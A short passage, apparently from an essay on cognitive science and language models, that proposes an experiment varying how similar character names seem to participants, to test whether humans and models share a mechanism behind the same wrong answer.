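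Researchers can't perform the same operation on people, but they could change how similar the names seem to participants. Half the participants would read that Pell was an old ferryman like Orrin, and the other half that he was a young soldier. If the illusion weakened in the second group, and the corresponding changes had the same effect in the models, there would be evidence for a shared mechanism beyond the shared wrong answer.
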